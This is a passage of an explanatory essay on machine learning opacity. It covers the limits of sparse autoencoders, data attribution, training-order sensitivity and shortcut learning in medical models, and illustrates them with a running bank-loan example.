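First, they added directions from a larger dictionary to a smaller one to see whether the reconstruction improved, which would mean the smaller dictionary was incomplete. It tended to improve when the added directions had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. In one dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 directions had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

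Next, they trained another autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries to see whether these could be broken down. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a direction's parts, a language model picked the right direction out of five in 73% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts accounted for only slightly more than half of the variation in the original directions.

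The penalty on active directions helps explain why larger dictionaries contain such compounds. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries uses two of them, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so it uses only "blue square". The second description has a lower penalty even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

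At the bank, one dictionary might describe an applicant as "young" and "self-employed", and another as "young and self-employed". Both could be accurate but would suggest different reasons for the refusal. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and did not test very large dictionaries.

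*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the dictionaries contain hidden redundancy, as well as directions with several meanings, the problem sparse autoencoders were supposed to solve.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

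Smith and colleagues also tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful. They expected a classifier based on a few meaningful directions to do better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary probe, which could pick up accidental patterns. But a classifier that used the single best direction couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 directions fitted them but did worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chats closed only about half of the gap between the single-direction classifier and the probe.

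One possible explanation for the result is that Gemma 2 has no simple concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect dictionary wouldn't list one. Another is that the model has such a concept but the autoencoder failed to learn it. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell which was true, but either way the dictionary lacked a concept that people needed. Their team lowered the priority of research on sparse autoencoders, though they don't consider the method useless.

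Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* after testing classifiers under difficult conditions. They describe in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* how early successes repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong, simple method for comparison.

One can reply that these experiments test whether autoencoders can detect concepts people already had in mind, when the real advantage of autoencoders is finding concepts nobody thought of. For example, Smith and colleagues found that one of the directions that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well without learning anything about harm. They corrected the data, which also helped the ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler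 methods could also uncover such flaws, such as looking at the texts a probe responds to most strongly.

The bank's engineer could use a dictionary this way. If a direction that raises the risk responds mainly to applications from one branch, he has something to investigate, even if the rest of the dictionary is flawed. He would need a complete list of directions only if he wanted to rule out other problems.

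### Words that a language model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a word from the model's vocabulary, so it needs no naming step. The method calculates which direction in a layer makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later in the text. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts to find a general readiness to produce the word. The Anthropic researchers applied this "Jacobian lens" mainly to their company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

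When researchers asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. After they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". The words from the lens can therefore correspond to directions that affect what the model says.

These directions never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but they can have a large effect on a particular task. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's full representation of a concept into the part made of word directions, typically 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the word-direction part put the substitute among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, scaled to the same strength, did so in only 5%.

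For other tasks, the words shown by the lens don't matter. The model broke lines at the right width when continuing a text, although the lens showed no numbers, so it was using a line length that the lens didn't show in words. When asked for the length, it answered 46, and numbers did appear in the lens. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't move the line breaks. In another experiment, "Spanish" appeared while the model continued a Spanish text, but replacing it with "French" had little effect on the continuation.

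Removing the strongest word directions reduced the model's accuracy on two-step reasoning questions to almost zero, but hardly affected its ability to classify sentiment. Anthropic says these representations aren't involved in most of what a language model does, including fluent speech and the recall of simple facts. At least in its basic form, the lens has no direction for a concept that takes more than one token to write. An article on Hugging Face, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model, but most of the evidence still comes from Anthropic.

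The lens wouldn't help the bank's engineer much. His network has only two possible outputs, "grant" and "refuse", so he would have to describe everything inside it with those two words.

### Chess concepts that nobody had named

A model may learn things that no existing word describes. Boge expects this problem when scientists explore data that no theory covers. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024), he also doubts that the network has concepts in the full sense, so he thinks it probably couldn't explain its discovery either.

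Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Before each move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it selected with worse ones it had explored, and looked for directions along which its activations were consistently higher for the selected continuation. They treated each such direction as a possible concept.

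They then applied two filters. To see whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely found the right moves, on positions that illustrated the concept. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. To see whether a concept was new, they checked whether activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its direction better than activations from games between strong human players could. This removed 27.1% of those left.

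Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, solved puzzles based on several of the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but they solved only 12 to 16 puzzles in each round, and the fourth grandmaster's gain was one puzzle. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles, and they say the puzzles varied in difficulty, so some of the improvement may come from practice or easier positions. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move for a concept in the first round but missed it in the last.

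The players' comments offer some further evidence. In one position, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop just to provoke a pawn move, then withdrew the bishop. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king and made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but recognised the purpose of the detour after seeing the solution.

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without names or definitions, so people may be able to overcome some representational opacity by acquiring the concept themselves. But these were some of the best players in the world, and in chess people can check whether a plan works. A loan applicant can't be expected to study dozens of old cases to understand a refusal.

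Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should invent words for such concepts, and that these words should be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be precise. They demonstrate the idea with one new word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. People could already describe both properties, so the examples show that a new word can convey a human idea to a model, but they are weaker evidence that a word can convey a model's idea to people. If the engineer invented a word for unit 317, he would still have to teach the applicant what it meant.

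### A list that doesn't bind the model

Even with leakage, a fact can change the result of a concept bottleneck model only by affecting at least one of the concept values. A list of concepts recovered from an ordinary network doesn't limit the network in this way, because the network still computes with its full activations. In the example with two units, the applicant's recent move led to the refusal even though the list didn't mention it.

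This also makes corrections less reliable. If the applicant proves that she isn't self-employed, the engineer can subtract that direction from the activations and rerun the rest of the network. But the network may have already used her supposed self-employment to calculate other values, which the dictionary lists under different names or not at all. In the bank's four-concept model, changing one number would correct the error unless another concept also contained information about her employment.

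The bank could make the recovered list binding by permanently running the network on the reconstructions. Every decision would then pass through the dictionary, so whatever the autoencoder left out would have no effect. The applicant whose risk was 1.025 would have a risk of 0.95 and get her loan. The bank would have to accept some changed decisions and test whether they are better or worse. It would also still have to check the concepts' names, as it would with built-in concepts.

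## Opacity about how training produced the model

Suppose the engineer works out that hidden unit 317 responds to applicants who recently moved from abroad, and that it raises their risk. He can then tell an applicant what the network did with her data, but not why training on the bank's 200,000 records produced such a unit or why it raises the risk by as much as it does. A second run on the same records might not have produced it, as happened with the nodes in Burrell's digit recogniser.

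Søgaard compares the two questions to two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis. She might point to evidence in the case in front of her, such as a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or she might refer to the cases she learned from and say that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

### How-opacity, training-opacity and learning opacity

Boge's how-opacity is about how training changes a network. He argues that it is independent of what-opacity, because researchers can reduce either one without reducing the other. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked how much information a network's hidden layers carried about the input and about the correct output. The layers first gained information about the output and then lost information about the input. The data were arbitrary patterns of dots on a sphere, so the finding was only about learning.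 Later work showed that the result depends heavily on the type of nonlinear function in the units. Chang and colleagues did the reverse in their particle physics study, finding out what their network relied on without looking at its training.

Søgaard calls a network training-opaque if experts can't say, on inspecting it, how in general its weights resulted from its training data. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, define learning opacity more broadly. It is a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and of the phenomena that appear along the way, some of which don't concern the origin of any particular weight:

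- Grokking: a network fits its training data but handles new cases badly, until much later its performance on new cases suddenly improves.
- Benign overfitting: a network fits its training data perfectly, including the errors in them, and still predicts new cases well.
- Saturation: units get into a range where their output hardly changes, so the weights that feed them barely move.

Søgaard's question about the bank's network is how the old records led to the weights around unit 317. Stein and Raidl would also ask why the network's performance on new applicants stayed poor for a week and then jumped. Even developers who can watch every step of training face both questions. Outsiders usually know less, because few companies disclose their training data.

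### Two borrowers in two orders

A perceptron is an early kind of neural network with a single layer. Suppose one is used to approve loans and has two inputs, an applicant's income and her time at her present address, each measured as a difference from the average. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and approves the loan if the sum is above zero.

Training starts with both weights at 0 and goes through past borrowers who repaid. Whenever the perceptron would have refused one of them, training adds that borrower's two numbers to the weights. (The full method also subtracts the numbers of defaulters the perceptron would have approved, but this example has no defaulters.) The records contain a nurse with the numbers (1, 0) and a plumber with (1, 1).

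If the nurse comes first, her sum is 0, which isn't above zero, so the learner adds her numbers to the weights, which become (1, 0). The plumber then gets 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, so the weights don't change. If the plumber comes first, the weights become (1, 1), and the nurse then gets 1, so they don't change again.

| Order | Final weights | Sum for a new applicant (−1, 2) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
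| Nurse, plumber | (1, 0) | −1 | Refuse |
| Plumber, nurse | (1, 1) | 1 | Grant |

Both models approve both past borrowers, and further training on the same records would change neither model. But they make opposite decisions about a new applicant who has a low income and has lived at her address for a long time. If the bank uses the first model, she can read its weights and see that her time at the address didn't count, but she can't see from them that this was because training used the nurse's record first.

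Søgaard argues that this sensitivity to order is enough to make a model training-opaque, even if it has only two weights. Each weight may depend on millions of examples and on their order, which developers often delete after training or never store. He makes an exception for methods that always produce the same model whatever the order, such as ID5R, which builds a decision tree one example at a time. In his view, the number of weights doesn't cause this kind of opacity. A naive Bayes spam filter may have millions of weights, but each comes from counting. If 300 of 1,000 spam emails contain "our", the share is 0.3 whatever order the emails came in.

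With two borrowers, however, recording the order removes the opacity, because the calculation above then explains both weights completely. A two-weight model is therefore opaque only when the record is missing or too long to follow. A log of ten million updates would be hard to follow even if each update changed only two numbers. Søgaard is right that a small model can have an opaque history, but the size of that history still matters.

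Søgaard estimates that a full account of training would have to summarise at least m × n² interactions for a network with n weights that saw m batches of data. The square is presumably there because every weight can affect the update of every other. If the bank's network, with its 1.4 million weights, saw 100,000 batches, that would be about 2 × 10¹⁷ interactions. He suggests predicting the finished model from a small number of dataset characteristics instead. With 20 characteristics, there would be 28 million relationships, which is still too many for anyone to take in, and the account would omit the history of training.

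### Starting weights, feedback and data

Stein and Raidl attribute learning opacity to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature.

The first property is sensitivity to initial conditions. A formula from population biology illustrates it: each generation's value is 4x(1 − x), where x is the previous value. A starting value of 0.51 gives a tenth value of about 0.530, while a starting value of 0.52 gives about 0.996.

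In networks, Stein and Raidl focus mainly on the strategy for drawing the random starting weights. They cite an experiment in which a network learned its task with one strategy but not with another that differed in a single parameter. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that tiny differences matter. Extremely small disturbances early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, though the effect diminished rapidly as training went on.

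Stein and Raidl's next property is feedback. The usual learning algorithm updates each weight like this:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

The slope of the loss with respect to one weight depends on the other weights. Take a model that multiplies its input by a and then by b. If the correct output for an input of 1 is 1, the squared-error loss is (1 − ab)². With a learning rate of 0.1 and a = 1, the next update raises a by 0.05 if b is 0.5, but by only 0.018 if b is 0.1. The same update also changes b, which alters the next slope for a.

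Researchers struggle to find a manageable formula for the path a realistic network's weights take during training, and Stein and Raidl think feedback might be the reason. Researchers therefore run experiments and generalise from them. These experiments have weaknesses, such as designs that favour the result the researchers want and statistical tests whose assumptions rarely hold, and some findings have failed to replicate.

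Training is also sensitive to the data and their order. In one study, a network's accuracy on new images depended on whether, and for how long, it was trained on squares, circles and equilateral triangles before more varied shapes. In another, by Koh and Liang, altering one training image by an amount too small to see reversed the model's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

A developer can have a perfect description of her system in the code, the data and the settings, whereas a meteorologist can never measure the atmosphere exactly. But Stein and Raidl say the developer often lacks pragmatic understanding. She can't predict even roughly what a choice will lead to without running the training, so she has to guess and try again.

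### From complex to irreducible

Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of learning, not from a lack of access or cognitive limits. Removing the three properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so some sources of opacity "may be irreducible".

This step assumes that people can't understand a process for as long as it has these properties, and some of Stein and Raidl's own examples count against that. The population formula has an exact solution:

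value after n steps = sin²(2ⁿ × arcsin √starting value)

Anyone who knows the starting value can use this to jump straight to the tenth step, but the results remain just as sensitive to that value. The perceptron likewise remains sensitive to order after someone has recorded the order. Stein and Raidl's main example of feedback is a model of predators and prey, in which each hunt depends on the sizes of both populations and also changes them. They acknowledge in a footnote that researchers can describe the two populations mathematically even when they can't describe each animal that way.

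Cognitive limits also seem to matter more than Stein and Raidl allow. Pragmatic understanding means foreseeing a result without doing the exact calculation, and people need it only because they can't do the calculation in their heads.

Stein and Raidl's evidence better supports a narrower claim, that there may be no explanation of a large network's exact weights much shorter than repeating the training. Less detailed explanations could still exist, for example of which starting weights prevent a network from learning. Stein and Raidl themselves consider the search for the right level of detail promising.

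### Tracing a prediction to past examples

The applicant may not need the whole history if the bank can tell her which past borrowers led to her refusal. Finding them is called data attribution. The most direct test is to remove an example, retrain and see whether the prediction changes. The result for the same example can differ between training runs. In the perceptron that saw the nurse first, removing the nurse leaves weights of (1, 1) and the new applicant gets her loan, while removing the plumber makes no difference. In the other perceptron, removing the plumber turns the approval into a refusal, and removing the nurse makes no difference.

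To test every borrower this way, the bank would have to train its network 200,000 more times. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

influence = slope of the loss on the prediction × inverse of the curvature × slope of the loss on the training example

Each slope is a list with one entry per weight. Roughly, an example has a large influence if the adjustments that improve the model on that example also make the prediction in question more likely. The curvature corrects for how sharply the loss rises in different directions. For the bank's network, the curvature is a table of about 2 trillion numbers, so researchers have to approximate it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) add in *Under the Influence* that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens.

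In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate the influence of training data exactly by working backwards through every step of training. They fix the starting weights and the order of the data, and ask how this particular model would have turned out without certain data, whereas most researchers estimate how a new model trained without that data would behave on average. In the usual setting, part of any method's error is "irreducible" because it comes from random differences between runs. Fixing the random choices eliminates that part. Some opacity about training that looks permanent may therefore come from a failure to record those choices.

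To test their method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model and compared its losses with their predictions. For an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

The Gemma test covered only fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The predictions also became less accurate when more data was removed. Explaining a single prediction takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and developers may have to modify the training procedure for the method to work. A bank could afford this for one disputed refusal, but hardly for all of them.

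### Tests on language models

Sindlinger and colleagues studied the main stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. They selected cases that only the model trained on the full data got right, and checked how many of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern or supported the fact.

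| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten, best method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", but not "there are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words like "anymore" that need a negation | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", but not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, from a general collection of texts | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

These figures come from comparing each correct sentence with an incorrect one, which isn't possible for someone who doesn't know the right answer.

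Many of the other sentences were loosely relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". With one method, 66% of the most influential Wikipedia sentences for a fact mentioned only half of it, such as Paris without France. That may be a fault in the method, but it may also reflect how models learn. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on the facts by less than 4 percentage points, from about 20%, so the models apparently got many of their correct answers from other text.

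In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on documents about made-up functions and rules, so they knew in advance which documents taught each one. An attribution method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each function, but less than 10% when 50 documents did. A simple search for matching words did well throughout.

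Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the standard loss, which multiplies the signal from each word by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If the model now predicts a word with 99% certainty, the word's signal shrinks to a hundredth, even if the model learned the fact from that word. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, so the information had been recoverable.

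Results for larger models are less encouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of actually changing the data. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues propose their own method but still call the task "a fundamental open problem".

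*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one type of attribution method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A bank would have a motive to do this if its model were accused of learning from discriminatory records.

### Named concepts with unexplained weights

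The perceptron already has an explicit concept structure. Its only variables are income and time at the address, and anyone can read their weights. Yet time at the address has a weight of 0 in one model and 1 in the other, and we can't explain the difference from the variables' names.

The same question could arise for the bank's four-concept model. If training gave payment history a weight of 3, the applicant can see that it counts for more than debt burden, but not why the records led to 3 rather than 2.5. The bank can investigate why, because the final step has only four weights. It could fit them with a method that gives the same result regardless of the order of the records, then refit without a group of borrowers and see what changes. If one fit takes a hundredth of a second, leaving out each of the 200,000 borrowers in turn takes about 33 minutes.

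The component that turns 400 features into the four values is harder to investigate. As in any concept bottleneck model, the bank decides in advance which concepts the layer may use, and it can compare predictions with labels to check whether the model has learned them. But the labels may not determine where a concept's boundary lies. Suppose they cover only people with no late payments and people with ten. Two training runs could fit all of these people, yet one could give someone with four late payments a 0.4 and the other a 0.5. For the applicant, that was the difference between a refusal and a loan. If the bank calculates payment history by a written rule instead, whoever wrote the rule chose the boundary and can give reasons for it.

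## Opacity about what the model tracks in the world

A bank could name every variable in its loan model, check the arithmetic and keep a full record of training, and still not know whether those variables have anything to do with why people repay their loans.

It can be unclear what a model tracks in the world even if the model is simple enough to run by hand. In 1971, Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether a city could become segregated without institutional racism. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. He repeated this until no coin had to move, and by then the board was segregated.

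Schelling showed with a model that fairly mild preferences could segregate a city, but not that they had done so anywhere. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, calls this gap link uncertainty, which is a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is meant to explain. Some limited evidence that such preferences had segregated real cities came about twenty years after Schelling's work.

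### Sullivan's three networks

Many philosophers think simple models provide more understanding than complex ones, but Sullivan argues that understanding is limited mainly by link uncertainty, whether or not the model is opaque. Someone who uses Schelling's model to study segregation doesn't need to know which programming language it runs in or where a particular coin went. She would learn very little from the inputs and outputs alone, but Sullivan thinks deep networks aren't that opaque. Developers know how they trained their networks and can check roughly which parts of an image affect the result.

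To support this, she compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque.

One network classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless, and its developers say it is more accurate than dermatologists. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous. Sullivan therefore thinks they can use the network to understand and explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least for white patients, who supplied most of the training images.

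Another network predicts sexual orientation from photographs of white American users of dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man in 91% of pairs, and a lesbian from a straight woman in 83%. Its developers, Wang and Kosinski, took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape. But they acknowledged that the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Other research also counts against the theory, so the evidence linking the network's predictions to prenatal hormones is very weak despite their high accuracy.

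The third network, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. Sullivan places it between the other two because doctors know a good deal about which records matter for a diagnosis but often don't know why a patient falls ill. In her terms, it offers a "how-possibly" explanation, because it shows that one can predict schizophrenia from past records but doesn't show what causes it.

Sullivan's comparison is uneven because she judges the networks on different questions. She evaluates the melanoma network on identifying which moles are dangerous, but the face network on explaining where sexual orientation comes from. The melanoma network would also have done badly at explaining why moles become cancerous.

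### Beisbart's reply

*Digging deeper with deep learning?* (Beisbart, 2025) starts from the view that a person understands why something happened only if they have an explanation that is at least roughly correct, have good reasons to accept it, and can reason with it, for instance about what would have happened in other circumstances. The explanation must also contain something like a law, a cause or a mechanism.

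He then imagines a scientist who has trained a network to forecast the weather and knows what its inputs and outputs mean, but little else about it. When it predicts a thunderstorm, she can argue that the air had certain properties this morning, that later weather depends on those properties in the way the network calculates, and that a storm will therefore come. But the middle step doesn't identify any law or cause. A conventional weather simulation may be just as hard to follow, but its authors built in the equations for the motion of air, so she would know that it contained laws. She doesn't know whether the network also contains an explanation, or what that explanation would be.

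Beisbart discusses a 2023 study in which a network trained on the orbits of the planets recovered Newton's law of gravitation. He calls the result "explanation in, explanation out" because the researchers had built two of Newton's other laws into the network.

Sullivan and Beisbart mean partly different things by "understanding". Sullivan chooses not to define it and asks whether people can gain insight into a phenomenon from a model together with the surrounding evidence. Beisbart asks whether a person who has a single prediction knows why it is true. He accepts that networks can improve what philosophers call objectual understanding, a grasp of how the parts of a subject are connected. They agree that Deep Patient can suggest correlations worth studying but doesn't explain why a patient became ill. Sullivan discusses explanations of what actually happens and concludes that Deep Patient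 can't yet provide them, although Beisbart says she leaves such explanations out.

They still disagree about whether strong outside evidence is enough. Beisbart argues that a model can demonstrably track correlations in the world without explaining anything. The melanoma network supports his argument, because evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer doesn't show that this network relies on the mole's appearance. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists surgical skin markings among the features that networks have exploited in images of skin. If surgeons draw on the skin around moles that already worry them, a network could become more accurate by detecting the ink.

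To rule this out, researchers have to find out what the network responds to, which is the kind of understanding Beisbart requires. Sullivan partly concedes this when she says that tests can expose an unsuitable model, such as one that tells wolves from dogs by the snow behind them. But researchers could test the mole network without reading its weights, by covering the ink and running it again. Sullivan is therefore right that doctors don't need to follow every step of the computation, but they need evidence about this particular network as well as about moles.

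### Link opacity and link uncertainty

Facchini and Termine's taxonomy includes link opacity, which they note resembles Sullivan's "link uncertainty". Both terms concern whether a model represents what actually happens or only what might happen. Facchini and Termine define link opacity as a lack of information in the model about causes, mechanisms or laws, whereas Sullivan's term refers to a lack of evidence that the model fits the world.

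Schelling's model had a great deal of link uncertainty because nobody had yet confirmed its mechanism, but little link opacity because it spells that mechanism out. A network that forecasts rain from barometer readings would be the reverse, because there is plenty of evidence that rain often follows a fall in air pressure, but the network contains nothing about why.

To analyze causes, Facchini and Termine use three questions based on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl: what to expect on seeing salt in the water, what will happen if salt is added, and what would have happened if it had been added. Observations are enough to answer the first question, but the other two also require assumptions about what causes what.

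The bank's letter to the applicant blurs this distinction. It may be true that the model would have granted the loan with a debt burden of 0.75, but the bank's records don't settle the causal question of whether the lower debt burden would have made her more likely to repay.

### Discovery with an opaque model

A model whose link to the world is doubtful can still be useful if nobody treats its output as a finding. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) uses the old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they defend them. He argues that opacity is a problem only in the context of justification.

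His clearest case comes from knot theory. Mathematicians can describe a knot by its geometry or by algebraic quantities such as its signature, and some suspected the two were connected. In 2021, a team trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so a connection seemed likely.

The team then measured how much each input affected the network's errors. Three quantities stood out, and the mathematicians combined them into a new one, which they called the natural slope. They found counterexamples to their first conjecture about it, revised it and proved the result:

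|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume ÷ (injectivity radius)³

Here c is a fixed number, and the volume and injectivity radius are two more geometric quantities. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so the theorem would still be true if the network had been right for a bad reason.

One could object that measuring the effect of each input was a way of looking inside the network. Duede replies that the inputs already had known meanings, and that the team could have found the same three inputs by trying different combinations, only more slowly.

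Duede's other case, which has no proof to support it, is a network that predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. It scored 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. Scientists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. None of the three was an input or output of the network. Duede says it doesn't matter whether the network represents these quantities, because the improved theory is justified by its fit with physical principles and its own predictions. That standard is reasonable, but a later measurement could overturn the theory, which couldn't happen to the theorem.

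Beisbart accepts that networks are useful for discovery and objects only to their use in justification. The bank can't defend its refusals by appealing to discovery, because it acts on the model's output without testing it first. It could use that defence if it treated the model only as a source of ideas about why people default.

### When machines construct the features

In the knot case, mathematicians had defined every input, but deep networks often construct their own features from raw data. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti examines how much control scientists lose as a result. He names two conditions for control. Under the tracking condition, the method must respond to the standards of the scientists' field, and the scientists must be able to show that it does. Under the tracing condition, at least one of the scientists must be able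 to follow, in terms the field accepts, how the method reached its result.

Tracing is difficult when a network constructs its own variables from psychiatric brain scans. Ratti's example of failed tracking is shortcut learning, in which a model predicts well from features of the data that have little to do with the phenomenon.

Ratti thinks scientists keep partial control, because they choose the problem, the data and the measure of success. For example, they decide whether missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. But the method also influences them. Biologists who adopt such models tend to shift from explaining cancers to classifying them, because the models classify well.

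These choices give limited protection against shortcuts, because a dataset can represent a hospital's patients perfectly and still contain incidental patterns from how the hospital examines them.

### Models that follow the doctor's suspicion

Deep Patient, a medical model, seems to have done this. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained it on the records of more than 700,000 patients. They tested how well it predicted 78 medical problems in 76,214 patients who had at least ten earlier records and a new diagnosis in 2014. It was 15% more accurate than competing methods.

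But the model had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so future diabetics don't stand out by the number of tests they have had. For other diseases, doctors order tests when they are already worried. Sullivan concludes that the model partly tracks doctors' earlier decisions to test. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it accounts for an otherwise odd failure.

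Similar problems occur with images. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) reported one for hip X-rays in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* examined models trained, as in published studies, on images of infected patients from one dataset and uninfected people from another. Any difference between the datasets, even one unrelated to the lungs, therefore helped to predict the disease. Most of the models' performance came from such shortcuts, and the models did poorly on new data.

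Named concepts can reveal such a shortcut. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the concepts it relied on most was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Doctors use these on people they already believe to be ill, so a radiologist who sees "wiring" on the list knows that something is wrong with the model.

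### A severity score that follows the scanner

The shortcut is much harder to notice if the concept is named after what it is meant to track. Suppose a hospital group trains a concept called "arthritis severity" on 1,000 knee X-rays. A specialist clinic with an old scanner took half of them, and a general hospital with a new scanner took the rest.

| Label | Clinic's scanner | General hospital's scanner |
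|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 | 50 |
| Mild | 50 | 450 |

If the concept's value is high for every image from the clinic and low for all the others, it matches 900 of the 1,000 labels. An auditor who looks only at the concepts' names and accuracy will see a sensible name and a score of 90%. But the concept may carry no information about the knee beyond what the choice of scanner reveals. This differs from leakage, in which a concept carries extra information about the answer.

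Describing an existing network with concepts can make this opacity worse. *AnyBottle* (2026) builds concept bottleneck models that imitate a trained network, and warns that a faithful imitation may reproduce the network's shortcut without exposing it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) explains that if a model relies on a patient's sex, a probe may wrongly indicate that it relies on income or body mass index, because they are correlated with sex. An audit also can't show that a model depends on the scanner if "scanner" isn't among the concepts it tests.

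### How to validate a concept

The hospital group could test the severity score in a new setting where scanner type isn't linked to severity. At a hospital that uses one scanner for everyone and where half the patients have severe arthritis, the score would be right only half the time. But if another group divides its patients between the same two types of scanner in the same way, the score will be right 90% of the time there too. The COVID-19 study warns that tests on outside data can miss a shortcut for this reason, since the same shortcut may work in both places. The group could also check its existing data by looking only at the clinic's 500 images, where the score is high for both mild and severe cases.

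An intervention tests more directly what a model's score depends on. Technicians could X-ray the same 100 knees on both scanners. The condition of the knees stays the same, so if the scores change, they depend on the scanner. Where a second X-ray isn't possible, researchers can alter the image. *RoentMod* makes synthetic changes to chest X-rays to find shortcuts. *Mask of Truth* covers parts of medical images to see whether a model still works without the relevant region. It found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but performance on eye images showed no sign of a problem. Covering the whole region won't reveal every shortcut, because a model may look at the right part of an image and use the wrong feature of it.

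The labels need checking too. If radiologists graded severity from the same X-rays, the score may reproduce their mistakes. An independent measurement, such as cartilage thickness on an MRI scan, can show whether the score and the labels both correspond to the state of the joint.

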